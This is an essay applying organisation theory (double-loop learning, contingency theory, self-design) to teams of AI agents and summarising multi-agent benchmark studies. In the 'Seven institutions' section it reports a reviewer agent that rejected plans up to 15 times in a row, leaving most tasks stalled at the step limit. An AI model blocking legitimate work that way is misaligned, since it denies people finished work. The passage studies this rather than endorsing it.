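Nobody has questioned the goal. The formula contains no term for whether satisfaction scores are worth pursuing, whether they reflect what customers think, or why the goal was originally 90. The level changes, but the dimension and the weights are fixed, and they now govern how the goal is set. An AI collective that raises its pass mark by two points after every success is in the same position. Double-loop learning would require it to reconsider the formula or what the formula is applied to. That might happen, for example, if someone noticed the drop from 90 to 83 and asked whether the desk should accept it.

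Research on real targets supports the general idea that goals depend on past goals and results. Mezias, Chen and Murphy (2002), in *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization*, found that both the previous target and the gap between performance and target influenced the current target. The exact formula has less support. Bromiley and Harris (2014), in *A comparison of alternative measures of organizational aspirations*, compared how well three models explained companies' research spending, earnings uncertainty and misreporting of accounts. The weighted average, which is closest to Cyert and March's equation, did worst.

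One rival model switches between two targets. A firm below its industry's average aims for that average, and a firm above it aims for 5% more than its own last result. For the support desk, this would give a goal of 80 instead of 83. Bromiley and Harris inferred the companies' goals from their performance, so their result shows which formula best predicts behavior but is weaker evidence of how managers set targets. In any case, the switching model is as mechanical as the weighted average.

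The weights can shift too. Luo and Shinkle (2024), in *Environmental Context and Organizational Aspiration Determination*, studied the sales targets that US public companies used in setting managers' pay between 2006 and 2016. In fast-changing environments, companies gave more weight to recent results, both their own and their peers', and less to the old target. In more complex environments, they gave more weight to their own results and less to their peers' results and the old target. The managers may have thought hard about these changes or made them out of habit, and a statistical pattern cannot show which. If the weights follow the environment in a regular way, a more general formula may describe them as well, and we would then have to ask whether anyone has examined that formula.

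### Moving a boundary or adding a variable

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, draw a related distinction between moving the boundary of a rule and adding a variable that the rule lacked. They propose a five-step procedure, O-I-B-A-R (OPEN, IS, BUT, ACTION, RESULT), to record where an organization's rules stop working, so that an AI system does not apply them everywhere.

One of their examples is the rule that when a customer disputes a price or refund, the agent should acknowledge the customer's feelings before discussing a solution. The OPEN step states the rule and where it applies. The IS step records a condition under which the rule works, such as when a customer is upset and has not yet said what they want. The BUT step records a failure, in which a customer keeps asking how much the refund will be, the agent keeps expressing sympathy, and the customer becomes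 angrier. Comparing the two cases reveals a variable the rule omitted, which is whether the customer needs to be heard or needs a number. In the ACTION step, the agent finds out which it is and responds accordingly.

RESULT can then confirm the rule, move its boundary or show that another variable is missing. Li and Zhao give the example of a method for selecting the k largest of n items, which works well when k is small relative to n. If a team uses the method whenever k/n is below 0.10 and it performs badly at 0.08, the team can lower the limit. But if the method fails because it alters data that another part of the program still needs, a limit on k/n can't describe when it fails, and the team needs a new variable, such as who owns the data.

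Li and Zhao connect the second kind of update with double-loop learning, because a failure that the existing variables cannot explain prompts people to examine those variables. The connection is useful but loose, because adding most missing variables improves the means without changing the goal. For example, knowing what a customer needs helps the agent choose between sympathy and a number, but the goal is still to settle the dispute.

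Whether a new variable changes the goal or only the means depends on the role it plays. In Li and Zhao's example, a customer might reject the refund because similar customers received more, which suggests that the rule should take fairness into account. If the company considers fairness only because customers who feel cheated tend to leave, it has learned something about how to keep customers. If it decides that similar customers should receive similar refunds even when none of them would find out, it has adopted a new standard. The support desk could likewise use reopened tickets to predict which cases need a specialist, which would leave G unchanged, or it could change G by treating them as failures in their own right.

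Even the choice between moving a boundary and adding a variable takes expert judgement, and Li and Zhao expect people to disagree about it. They have only proposed their procedure and a plan for testing it, so there is no evidence yet that it improves decisions.

They also give a way to judge how much it means when no new variable turns up. Suppose each case independently has a probability p of revealing one. If T cases in a row reveal nothing, then with confidence 1 − δ,

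p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/T)

For 100 cases and 95% confidence, the bound is about 3%, so the support desk could still get up to 30 revealing tickets a month. The bound no longer holds if the cases change or if people stop reporting failures. Customers who give up don't reopen their tickets, so a month with few reopened tickets may mean either that the desk's standards are adequate or that customers have left.

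### The objection from fixed outer constraints

One objection is that a fixed metric cannot disqualify an AI collective from double-loop learning, because every organization operates under some constraint it cannot remove. A company has to pay its bills, and a hospital has to obey the law. Simon observed that organizations keep adapting their objectives to their customers' changing values because they cannot survive without those customers. Ashby's ultrastable system also works within fixed limits. If a fixed outer constraint ruled out double-loop learning, no human organization could ever have done it.

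The objection is right about constraints, but Argyris and Schön require only that some of an organization's values in use change, not that it be free to revise all of them at once. The chemical firm could reconsider growth and predictability even though it still had to stay solvent.

But solvency is a limit, which rules out some options and leaves the rest open. The support desk's owner might be able to afford either quick answers or lasting solutions, and would have to decide between them on other grounds. Maximizing a score settles the choice between any two options that score differently. If a collective always keeps the version with the highest score, it can adopt a new goal only when that goal raises the score, so its lower-level goals remain means of raising the score however often they change.

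In Simon's idealized model, "economic man" maximizes, picking the best of all the available options, while "administrative man" satisfices, accepting one that is good enough. A collective can likewise use the same metric as a score to maximize or as a threshold to meet. If it must pass 80% of its tests and can choose freely among the versions that do, it has room for goals that the tests do not measure. A more demanding threshold leaves less room. If only one version reaches 80%, the threshold determines the choice as completely as ranking the versions by score would.

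The same reasoning has to apply to people. A company that kept or revised its quality standards solely according to their effect on profit would be learning in a single loop with respect to profit. Conversely, an AI collective with a fixed budget and a fixed list of forbidden actions could still learn in a double loop if it could choose among several goals within those limits and change its choice based on experience. A fixed metric therefore rules out double-loop learning only when it determines every choice between goals.

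### Questions to ask of any system

Anyone reporting a change of goals should specify whether the level, the measure, the content or the revision rule changed, and in which system. "The agents changed their goals" could mean that a planner gave a programmer a different subtask, or that the collective adopted a new standard for choosing between versions of itself. It also helps to say how central the changed norm is. Argyris and Schön note that a firm can alter one norm for product quality without much effect on anything else, but changing its norms for growth and predictability would force changes throughout.

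Whether a change is double-loop learning depends partly on the evidence that prompted it. Double-loop learning responds to what pursuing the old goal produced, such as the 180 reopened tickets, so a random edit that happened to raise a score does not qualify. The lesson drawn from the evidence may also be false. Argyris and Schön borrow March's term "superstitious learning" for cases in which people mistake a sequence of events for cause and effect, as when managers credit a new policy for profits that rose because the market improved. If the support desk adopted a new standard in the same month that the company fixed a major software fault, a drop in reopened tickets would be weak evidence that the standard worked.

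One way to tell a change of goals from a change of means is to find out who or what judged the change, and by which standard. TheorizeIt's *Administrative behavior, theory of*, a summary of Simon's theory, states that evidence can validate a choice of means, but only authority or agreement can validate a choice of ends. So if a collective can prove by experiment that its new goal is better than the old one, the experiment must have scored both against a third standard. That standard is the real goal, and the next question is whether the collective can change it. If a person approved the new goal, the person and the collective may have done the learning together.

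The best evidence of whether a new standard governs later decisions comes from cases where the old and new standards would lead to different choices. Suppose the support desk has announced that lasting solutions come first. An agent can close a ticket in 8 minutes without checking the solution, or in 12 minutes with the check. If the agents still skip the check whenever the queue is long, and the software that selects between versions of the desk still favors the faster ones, then handling time is still the governing standard.

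## Fitting structure to the task

Whether an AI collective benefits from adding a reviewer or letting its programmer question the planner depends on the work. Organizational researchers have studied which structures suit which kinds of work since the 1950s, and engineers now run similar comparisons on groups of AI agents. In both fields, people have to decide what counts as good performance before they can say which structure is better.

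### The two watchmakers

Herbert Simon's account of organizations starts from bounded rationality, the idea that people have too little knowledge, attention and computing power to find the best option in a complex situation, so they settle for one that is good enough. Dividing a large problem gives each person a part small enough to handle. Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) point out in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* that agents built on language models are bounded too, because each has a limited context and only partial information about what the others are doing.

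*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) illustrates the value of stable subassemblies with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly, which falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

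If either man has a 1% chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part, Tempus has a 0.99^1000 chance of finishing a watch he starts, or about 43 in a million. Hora has a 0.99^10 chance of finishing a subassembly, or about nine in ten. Simon calculated from this that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. Saltzer (1996) corrected the figure in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, notes for a computer systems course at MIT. Simon had counted the work lost per interruption instead of per finished assembly.

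In the corrected version, each part takes 1/(1 − p) tries on average, and every try requires the watchmaker to rebuild everything before it. The expected number of steps for an assembly of k parts is then

S(k) = ((1 − p)^(−k) − 1) / p

Tempus needs S(1000) steps, while Hora needs 111 × S(10) because his watch takes 100 small subassemblies, ten larger ones and the final assembly. The first row of the table gives Saltzer's result, and the other rows apply the same formula to rarer interruptions.

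| Chance of interruption per part | Steps for Tempus | Steps for Hora | Tempus's time relative to Hora's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,316,257 | 1,174 | 1,973 times |
| 0.001 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 times |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 times |

Hora's method always takes at least 110 extra steps to join the subassemblies. That is a small waste if nothing interrupts him, but the method saves an enormous amount of work when interruptions are common. For AI agents, the counterpart of a phone call is an error that spoils the work done so far. A more reliable model therefore gains less from dividing the job into separately checked pieces.

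Hora also works alone. His advantage comes from dividing the watch, and a single agent could get the same benefit by saving and testing one module at a time. The story therefore supports dividing a task into stable parts, but not giving each part to a different agent. It also doesn't show that an organization needs bosses. Simon used "hierarchy" to mean any system made of parts within parts, whether or not one part has authority over another.

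### Nearly decomposable systems

If several agents share the work, the designer has to decide where to divide it. Simon's answer was to look for near-decomposability, which he explained with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

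For each degree of temperature difference, heat flows quickly between neighbouring cubicles in the same room, slowly between neighbours on either side of a room wall, and not at all directly between cubicles that share no wall. If we put these rates in a table and list the cubicles room by room, the large rates form square blocks along the diagonal, and every rate outside the blocks is small or zero. Simon called a system with this pattern nearly decomposable. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the slow changes.

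One way to fit structure to the task is to put people or agents whose work interacts strongly in the same unit and have the units exchange summaries. Six coding agents who all talk to one another form 15 pairs. If they split into two teams of three with one link between the teams, only seven pairs remain. The split works if the team building the payment system needs to know little more about the search system than how to call it.

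In his introduction to a reprint of *The architecture of complexity*, Paul Cilliers called Simon "a little optimistic" about the links between units. Their effects are nonlinear, so a link that carries little traffic can still matter a lot. For example, if the search team changes how it writes dates, one short message may be all that keeps the payment system from failing. A designer can't identify the weak links just by counting messages.

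### Which structure for which conditions

Simon's argument applies to complex systems of every kind, whereas contingency theory is specifically about organizations. Contingency theorists study which structures suit which conditions, and they call this match "fit."

In *The Management of Innovation*, Burns and Stalker (1961) distinguished mechanistic from organic management in British firms, many of which had to adapt to new technologies and markets after the Second World War. A mechanistic firm gives each employee precise duties, methods and powers, so employees also know what to leave to others. In an organic firm, duties shift with the problem at hand, and people consult colleagues at their own level as much as those above and below. The mechanistic form suits stable conditions, and the organic form suits changing ones. A coding pipeline with fixed prompts resembles a mechanistic firm,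 while a group of agents that choose their own roles resembles an organic one.

Joan Woodward surveyed about 100 manufacturing firms in south Essex and published the full results in *Industrial Organization* (1965). Commercial success did not follow any single set of management principles, but the firms' structure varied with their production technology. The typical number of management levels was three in firms making single items or small batches, four in mass production, and six in continuous processes such as chemicals. The more successful firms tended to be close to the typical structure for their type of production.

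In *Organizations in Action* (1967), James Thompson distinguished three kinds of interdependence between tasks and matched each with a method of coordination. The examples in the last column apply his scheme to AI agents.

| Interdependence | How the parts depend on one another | Coordination | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Each part contributes to the whole but does not need the others' output | Standard rules | Ten agents each summarize a different report in the same format |
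| Sequential | One part's output is the next part's input | Plans and schedules | A planner hands a specification to a programmer |
| Reciprocal | Each part's output is an input for the other | Mutual adjustment | Two agents change both sides of one interface |

Mutual adjustment takes the most effort, because the parties have to keep talking as they work. Thompson therefore expected organizations to group reciprocally dependent jobs first, which is close to Simon's advice about strong interactions.

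Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch tested the idea of fit in *Organization and Environment* (1967). They compared six firms in plastics, where markets and technology changed quickly, with two in food and two in containers, the most stable of the three industries. They measured differentiation, which is how far departments differed in their goals, time horizons, formality and ways of dealing with people, and integration, which is how well the departments worked together. Differentiation makes integration harder because, for example, a research department that plans years ahead has trouble agreeing with a sales department that plans only weeks ahead.

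The best plastics firms were both highly differentiated and highly integrated. They used special coordinating departments and cross-functional teams, and their managers tended to discuss disagreements openly. The better container firm was much less differentiated and could integrate its departments mainly through the management hierarchy. Food firms fell in between. The study included only two container firms and two food firms, so it supports the claim that successful firms can look very different better than it supports an exact relationship between uncertainty and structure.

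### Structure as information processing

Jay Galbraith offered a single explanation for these findings in *Designing Complex Organizations* (1973). He defined uncertainty as the difference between the information a task requires and the information the organization already has. People have to get the missing information while they work, and a structure fits the task if it lets them process that much information.

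When tasks are predictable, rules are enough, because people can decide in advance what to do. People refer cases the rules don't cover to their managers. When managers have too many exceptions to handle, they can set targets and let their subordinates choose how to meet them. If that isn't enough, the organization can reduce the amount of information it needs to process, either by allowing slack, such as longer deadlines, or by creating self-contained units that each have all the skills for one product. Alternatively, it can process more information through better information systems or direct contact between departments.

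Suppose an AI support desk sends every unusual ticket to one coordinating agent. That agent can handle 50 of these tickets an hour, and a new product raises the number arriving from 40 an hour to 90. The desk could promise customers slower answers (slack), give each product its own complete team, supply the coordinator with better summaries, or let specialists consult one another directly. If it does none of these, answers will slow anyway, because the queue will grow by 40 tickets an hour.

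### Misfit, restructuring and choice

Galbraith's account explains which structure an organization needs but not when it will restructure. Lex Donaldson described the process as a cycle, which he called structural adjustment to regain fit. At first, an organization's structure suits its conditions. Then the conditions change, for example because the organization grows or starts selling new kinds of products, and the structure no longer suits them. When performance falls below a level that managers find acceptable, they restructure, and performance recovers.

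Misfit alone does not trigger restructuring. A firm may keep a poor structure while profits are high because the market is booming. For an AI collective, the change in conditions may be a larger code base or a new underlying model.

John Child objected to this picture of organizations adapting to their circumstances in a 1972 article on what he called strategic choice. Child argued that the people in power, whom he called the dominant coalition, have their own preferences. They can choose which markets to enter, and can sometimes change the conditions they face. They also decide what level of performance is good enough, and if structure has only a modest effect on performance, they can keep an arrangement they like and accept somewhat lower performance. Donaldson replied that managers do have this freedom, but that misfit eventually hurts a firm's performance and most firms in misfit then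 restructure.

Tests of fit have had mixed results. In 1969, researchers at Aston University reported that an organization's size predicted most features of its structure better than its technology did, contrary to what Woodward's work suggested. Johannes Pennings studied 40 branch offices of an American brokerage firm in 1975 and found that the match between structure and environment had little relation to their performance. Robert Drazin and Andrew Van de Ven's 1985 study of 629 public employment offices was more favorable. They found no support for fit when they tested one condition and one feature of structure at a time, but some when they compared each office's whole pattern with that of the best performers.

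Measurement explains part of the disagreement. Kessler, Nixon and Nord (2017), in *Examining Organic and Mechanistic Structures*, found that researchers had measured Burns and Stalker's two forms inconsistently, which makes the results hard to combine. The sociologist Gordon Marshall nevertheless judged that Burns and Stalker's main findings had held up after more than 25 years of research. The broad claim that no single structure suits all conditions has fared better than attempts to calculate the right structure for a given case.

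### When extra agents help

Researchers can run AI agents under five structures at once, which they can't do with a firm. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents worked separately and a program simply joined their outputs. Centralized teams had an orchestrator that divided the task and checked the results. In decentralized teams, agents debated with one another. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator and some direct contact between members. The researchers tested 260 configurations across six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They kept the tools, prompts and total computing budget the same, so each team member had fewer steps than an agent working alone.

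The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, the average score rose from 0.349 for a single agent to 0.631 for a centralized team, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could read regulatory filings while others looked at different evidence, and the orchestrator combined what they found. On a benchmark for crafting objects in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

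The records of the Minecraft runs show why. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to craft the wall. In Thompson's terms, the financial task was largely pooled and the crafting task sequential. Dividing the crafting task used up steps on messages without letting the agents do anything useful in parallel.

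Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of a task's cases. This agrees with the watchmaker calculation, in which subassemblies stop helping when interruptions are rare. The 45% figure may not last, since it comes from models from 2025 or earlier and from teams with a fixed budget. Their statistical model, which uses features such as the number of tools and the amount of coordination, picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. It explained only about 37% of the variation in scores, so it is more useful for choosing a structure than for predicting how well it will perform.

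As a model improves, it may reach a point where teammates hinder it. A collective designed for last year's model can then have the wrong structure even though its task and environment have not changed.

### Seven institutions on three models

Fei and colleagues tested how much the best structure depends on the model. They arranged agents according to seven historical political systems and ran each arrangement, along with a single agent, on 23 tasks such as managing a calendar and drafting emails. The table shows the average scores, in percent, for the single agent and the three arrangements that came first on at least one model.

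| Arrangement | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Tang China: a planner, a reviewer who can send plans back, and six ministries working in parallel | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| Mongol Empire: a chain of specialized agents | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Edo Japan: self-governing domains working in parallel | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |

The Tang arrangement ranked first on MiniMax and last on Gemini. Fei and colleagues traced its failure on Kimi to the reviewer, which rejected plans up to 15 times in a row. Of the 23 tasks, 18 reached the 32-step limit without approval. Tasks on Kimi took an average of 26.7 steps, compared with 5.9 on MiniMax. A review stage improves work only if the planner can satisfy the reviewer, and that depends on the model.

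Fei and colleagues reported a gap of 57 percentage points between the best and worst arrangements on MiniMax, but the worst was the single agent. The gap among the seven institutions was 45 points. On a second benchmark of 104 longer tasks, the gaps across all eight arrangements were only 8 to 12 points, and different institutions came first. Kimi, the weakest model on the first benchmark, was the strongest on the second.

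Each score comes from a single run, so some of these reversals may be chance. The institutions also differed in their number of agents and in the prompts describing the agents' characters, as well as in who reported to whom. The experiment gives good reason to retest a structure after changing the model, but it can't show that the Tang or Edo topology caused the difference.

### Who chooses the roles

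In the historical institutions, the designers chose every role. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Victoria Dochkina varied how much control agents had over their roles. Under one protocol, a coordinator analyzed the task and gave every other agent a role. Under the sequential protocol, the agents worked in a fixed order. Each saw the finished work of those before it, then chose a role or decided not to take part.

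With 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the sequential protocol scored 0.875 for quality and the coordinator 0.767. The sequential protocol also scored higher on DeepSeek v3.2 (0.829 to 0.738) and GLM-5 (0.800 to 0.713). In a pilot with eight agents on a smaller model, the sequential protocol scored 0.724, the coordinator 0.640, and agents with complete freedom, which all chose their roles at the same moment, only 0.503. These agents could see what roles others had taken in earlier tasks but not what anyone was doing in the current one, so they duplicated one another's work.

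Dochkina attributes the sequential protocol's success to combining a fixed order with free choice of roles. However, the order also gave later agents more information, since the last agent could read all the earlier results. The coordinator's agents worked in parallel and could not read one another's results. Galbraith's theory would predict that the sequence would do better on tasks with several dependent stages, even if someone else had assigned the roles. Separating the two explanations would require a sequence with assigned roles, which this comparison does not include.

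A separate test compared free-form roles with fixed ones. Letting agents choose their own roles raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.574 to 0.594 (3.5%) but lowered GLM-5's from 0.574 to 0.519 (9.6%). Dochkina concludes that only models above some threshold of ability benefit from organizing themselves. Two models are too few to locate a threshold, and the gain for the stronger one was small. The tasks were also synthetic, and other language models judged the answers. Still, the result is another reason not to assume that an organic structure will suit every collective that faces complex work.

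### A manager who can demand revisions

These comparisons change several things at once. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) changed only the manager's authority and the accompanying instructions. Teams of five agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager) wrote business reports about 43 laptops, using product specifications and customer reviews. The manager could send work back for revision up to twice in the hierarchical version, but could only comment in the flat version. Each version produced one report per laptop, with the same models in the same roles.

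Five language models scored the reports from 1 to 5. The flat teams scored slightly higher on usefulness (4.72 against 4.62) and, by a similar margin, on clarity of writing. The hierarchical teams used 51.5% more tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. Their reports were not longer, but contained 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could".

Because the researchers kept every draft, they could see that the hedging came in during revision. The first drafts by the hierarchical team's writer were much like the flat team's reports. When told to revise, the writer typically kept 88% of the text, softened its claims and added qualifications. This evidence doesn't depend on the judges, who often disagreed about scores. Two people who compared 20 pairs of reports preferred the flat version in 21 of 39 choices, which is close to an even split.

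Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager's authority helps when the manager can verify the work and hurts when the manager can only give an opinion. Results from *OrgAgent* are partly consistent with this. Its tasks all have answers that are easy to check, and its company-style hierarchy, with separate layers for planning, solving and final checks, beat a flat team on two question-answering benchmarks with all three models. With GPT-OSS-120B, for example, the hierarchy raised the score on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, from 31.1 to 63.1. But on a third benchmark, which requires reasoning about long stories, the flat team won with two of the three models, so ease of checking can't be the whole explanation.

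"Flat" also means different things in the two studies. In Agachan and colleagues' experiment, a flat team passes work along a line and stops. In OrgAgent, seven agents discuss the problem as equals for up to three rounds, which is why the flat team there used about two to five times as many tokens as the hierarchy. Without common definitions, results that compare different structures can appear to contradict each other. Kessler and colleagues found this difficulty in research on firms.

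### Toward an organizational science of agent teams

In *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) try to remove this confusion by separating three choices: who is on the team, how the members coordinate, and which procedure combines their work. Their software, IMACS, lets a researcher change one while keeping the others fixed. Its team roles, coordination methods and accountability labels come from management theory.

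In one experiment, researchers moved the label "accountable" from the team's chair to its critic. Voting and debate procedures did not use the label, so moving it could not affect their results. Under a procedure in which the accountable agent writes the final answer, the average score on a question-answering benchmark rose from 0.34 to 0.42. The critic ran on a different model, so moving the label also changed which model wrote the answer. The gain came from that change rather than from accountability itself, and with other models the chair could be the better choice.

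In the experiment, teams that were identical in every way that mattered still differed by about 0.17 within a single round of testing, with ten questions per team. Differences of that size in other small studies may therefore be noise. In the same work, no procedure clearly beat the best single model on quality, although which model was best varied by benchmark.

Since the best arrangement keeps changing, Chen and colleagues built a router that learns which procedure to use for each task. It tries a procedure, observes the result and updates its estimates. Donaldson's firm similarly restructures after poor performance, but the router doesn't wait for a crisis. In a simulation with 400 tasks, the router earned an average reward of 0.708, compared with 0.669 for the best fixed procedure. Trials with real models were too short to show whether the advantage holds outside the simulation.

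### What the search for fit leaves unchanged

The router's reward is r = q − λc, where q is the quality of the answer, c is the cost of the procedure relative to the most expensive one, and λ is the weight on cost. Suppose debate gives an answer of quality 0.90 at a relative cost of 1, and voting gives 0.75 at a relative cost of one third. If λ is 0.3, voting earns 0.65 and debate 0.60, so the router should learn to vote. If λ is 0.1, debate earns 0.80 and voting about 0.72, so it should learn to debate. Even with the same task, agents and answers, which structure fits depends on how much someone cares about cost, and the router can't change λ.

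The same is true of contingency theory in general. Let c now stand for the conditions an organization faces, and let P be its performance with structure S, as judged by its governing variables G. The structure that fits is

S*(c) = the S that maximizes P(S, c; G)

In Donaldson's cycle, c changes, performance falls, and the organization moves to a new S*. The organization uses G to judge when performance has fallen and when it has recovered, but the cycle includes no step for examining G. Restructuring to regain fit is therefore single-loop learning, however radical the new structure is. A department may acquire new goals, but these are means to the whole organization's performance.

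Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption when they apply organization theory to AI agents in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*. They call an organizational principle constructive if it raises the expected value of a performance metric over a set of tasks, compared with a baseline principle. In their comparison, management sets a firm's goals, and the user or provider sets the agents' goals. Dochkina's proposal likewise lets only people set the mission and leaves coordination settings to the system.

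If the people in charge choose the standard of performance, as Child argues, they can also reconsider it through double-loop learning. A run of failed reorganizations might prompt them to do so. But they might instead lower the standard until the existing structure meets it, much as the support desk's satisfaction goal drifted down towards its results. Contingency theory can't distinguish these responses, because it explains structure and takes the standard as given.

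The experiments on hierarchy show how much can depend on that standard. In Agachan and colleagues' reports, the manager's demands made the writer more cautious, and the judges marked the result down. The hierarchy in OrgAgent was also more cautious, but the benchmark there gives credit for declining to answer questions that have no answer. With GPT-OSS-120B, the hierarchy declined 37% of those questions and the flat team declined none. A collective that optimized for the judges' scores would tend to remove the manager's power to demand revisions, and one that optimized for the benchmark would tend to keep its layers of checking, but neither would find out how much caution its users need.

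## Organizations that redesign themselves, from firms to early agent networks

Self-design theorists worried that conditions change faster than anyone can find a structure to suit them, so they focused more on how members keep producing new structures than on finding the right one. Some also wanted members to keep questioning the organization's goals. By 1983, computer scientists were using the term "self-design" for networks of programs that reorganized themselves.

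### Tents and palaces

Hedberg and colleagues compared an organization with finely fitted parts to a palace. Such an organization performs well in a stable environment, because people can turn familiar work into standard procedures and define every responsibility precisely. But its parts depend on one another, so changing one requires changes throughout. Regular strategic reviews help little, because planning a new structure and dismantling the old one take so long that designers have to forecast the conditions the new one will face. Any errors in the forecast become part of the new structure.

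Organizations in changing surroundings need structures that are easy to change. In such an organization, members treat each arrangement as an experiment and sometimes discard a method that works well enough to try another. They take more satisfaction in skills and relationships that will outlast the next reorganization than in holding a particular post.

Hedberg and colleagues distinguish the processes that generate solutions from the learning through which members acquire and revise those processes. A repair shop, for instance, has a routine for diagnosing faults, and its mechanics can change that routine. Ideology, the members' shared outlook, is a level above both. If the mechanics all believe that no routine is permanent, they will revise theirs more readily. Outside designers can usefully work on this outlook.

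### How success leads to a crisis

The argument for tents rests mainly on case studies, by Hedberg and by Danny Miller and Henry Mintzberg, of organizations that had lost touch with their surroundings. People using standard procedures respond to particular cues and ignore variations within certain limits, so they keep following a procedure after the conditions it was meant for no longer hold. When a variation exceeds those limits, they try their other old procedures first, which delays the search for new ones.

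At the start of a crisis, managers typically assume the downturn is temporary and do more of what they did before. As money runs short, they cut research, training and maintenance to improve the accounts. They also drop goals they now consider superfluous, such as pollution control or equal employment opportunities. The organization's list of goals has changed, but the managers chose the cuts for their effect on the accounts, so these are changes of means. If the accounts recover, the managers conclude that their old methods were right, even though they have given up much of what they would need to develop new ones.

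If the trouble returns, members lose faith in their leaders and methods. Hedberg and colleagues call this unlearning, and they think people have to see old methods fail before they will invent replacements. By then the organization has the resources for only a few experiments, and it has little practice in settling conflicts, because growth used to provide something for everyone. Very few organizations survive, and they do so by finding new leaders and new surroundings. Self-design aims to let members unlearn gradually, so that they never have to do it all at once.

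### Six things to keep to a minimum

The seesaws in the title of *Camping on Seesaws* are six balances an organization has to maintain. For each, Hedberg and colleagues recommend a minimal amount of something managers usually want more of. They could equally have recommended minimal amounts of the opposites, but they thought organizations usually had too much order. Each prescription therefore has a lower limit as well as an upper one.

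Cooperation requires only minimal consensus. People with different backgrounds and overlapping responsibilities notice different things, and open disagreement brings these observations into decisions. But if members distrust their leaders or disagree about every long-term goal, they have no basis for deciding whose claims take priority.

Contentment should be minimal because discontent alerts an organization to problems. Formal monitoring can miss events nobody anticipated, whereas a dissatisfied employee may complain about a small fault before it becomes a crisis. But people who are too unhappy leave or stop contributing, and members will experiment only if they expect the organization to survive a failed experiment.

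A small financial reserve pays for those experiments, but a large one makes organizations complacent, and they keep outdated methods. Organizations also measure money far more precisely than anything else about themselves, so one that relies on its accounts may not notice a problem until it runs out of cash.

Minimal faith applies to both plans and goals. Plans help members anticipate what they will need to learn, but a detailed long-range plan wastes effort on events that never happen and discourages people from responding to what does happen. Hedberg and colleagues also want members to be ready to replace goals, and they describe explicit goals as images of aspirations that keep evolving. This prescription comes closest to double-loop learning.

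Minimal consistency means making small changes all the time. An organization that suppresses these changes eventually needs a revolution, and by then it is out of practice at changing. In a revolution, every unit must adjust to all the others at once, and the conflicts can exceed what people can settle by discussion. Small changes leave most of the work intact and give members time to learn from each one. Hedberg and colleagues recommend experiments even when current methods look optimal, because experiments test the assumptions behind that judgement.

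The case for minimal rationality is that analysis can look more certain than it is. A model leaves out detail, and adopting one usually means suppressing alternatives. Specialists may judge an analysis by the accuracy of its measurements or the efficiency of its algorithm, without asking whether the problem is important or the goals serve the organization's long-run interest. People who fought to launch a large project become attached to its answers, even if it addressed the wrong question.

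All six prescriptions serve the organization's long-term viability, which Hedberg and colleagues do not ask members to question. They claim that self-design maximizes viability. But nobody can calculate which of two goals will do more for a firm's survival over twenty years, so in practice viability is a constraint, like a company's need to stay solvent, and members can still choose among goals that meet it.

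### Members as designers

Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist, developed the idea in a 1977 article about organizations as self-designing systems. He too wanted the people who live with a design to evaluate and change it. In *Complicate Yourself*, a 1996 interview, he gave the example of the third crew of the Skylab space station. NASA kept asking the astronauts to take on more experiments in 1973, and they fell behind. By Weick's account, they turned off the microphone for 24 hours and spent some of the time reading and looking out of the window. NASA has since disputed that any such strike took place.

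Weick concluded that people do complex work better when they have more discretion within a framework of common values. In his version of the story, the crew used a kind of self-design that changes means but not goals, taking control of its schedule without reconsidering the purpose of the mission.

Weick's work on loose coupling helps explain how an organization can keep changing without falling apart. *Loose Coupling* (Weick, 1988) uses schools as its main case to describe organizations whose parts have only weak and occasional ties. One part can then adapt to local conditions or try something new without forcing the others to change, which is impossible in a rigid organization.

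Susan Mohrman and Thomas Cummings turned self-design into a procedure in *Self-Designing Organizations* (1989). As Cummings and Worley (2005) summarize it in their textbook, members lay the foundation by acquiring knowledge, deciding what they value and diagnosing the present organization. Then they design a new one, put it into practice and assess the results. The staff of a clinic, for example, might study how other clinics book appointments, then decide whether seeing the same doctor each time matters more than a short wait. They would check how well the current clinic fits that decision before drawing up a new schedule.

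Contingency theory takes the standard of performance as given, but in self-design the members choose it themselves. A group can choose its values once and never return to them, so self-design involves double-loop learning only if the members revise those values in response to what happens. For example, medical staff might try a new schedule, find that patients with urgent problems go elsewhere, and change their minds about what matters. The process allows for this, since Cummings and Worley describe it as "never finished".

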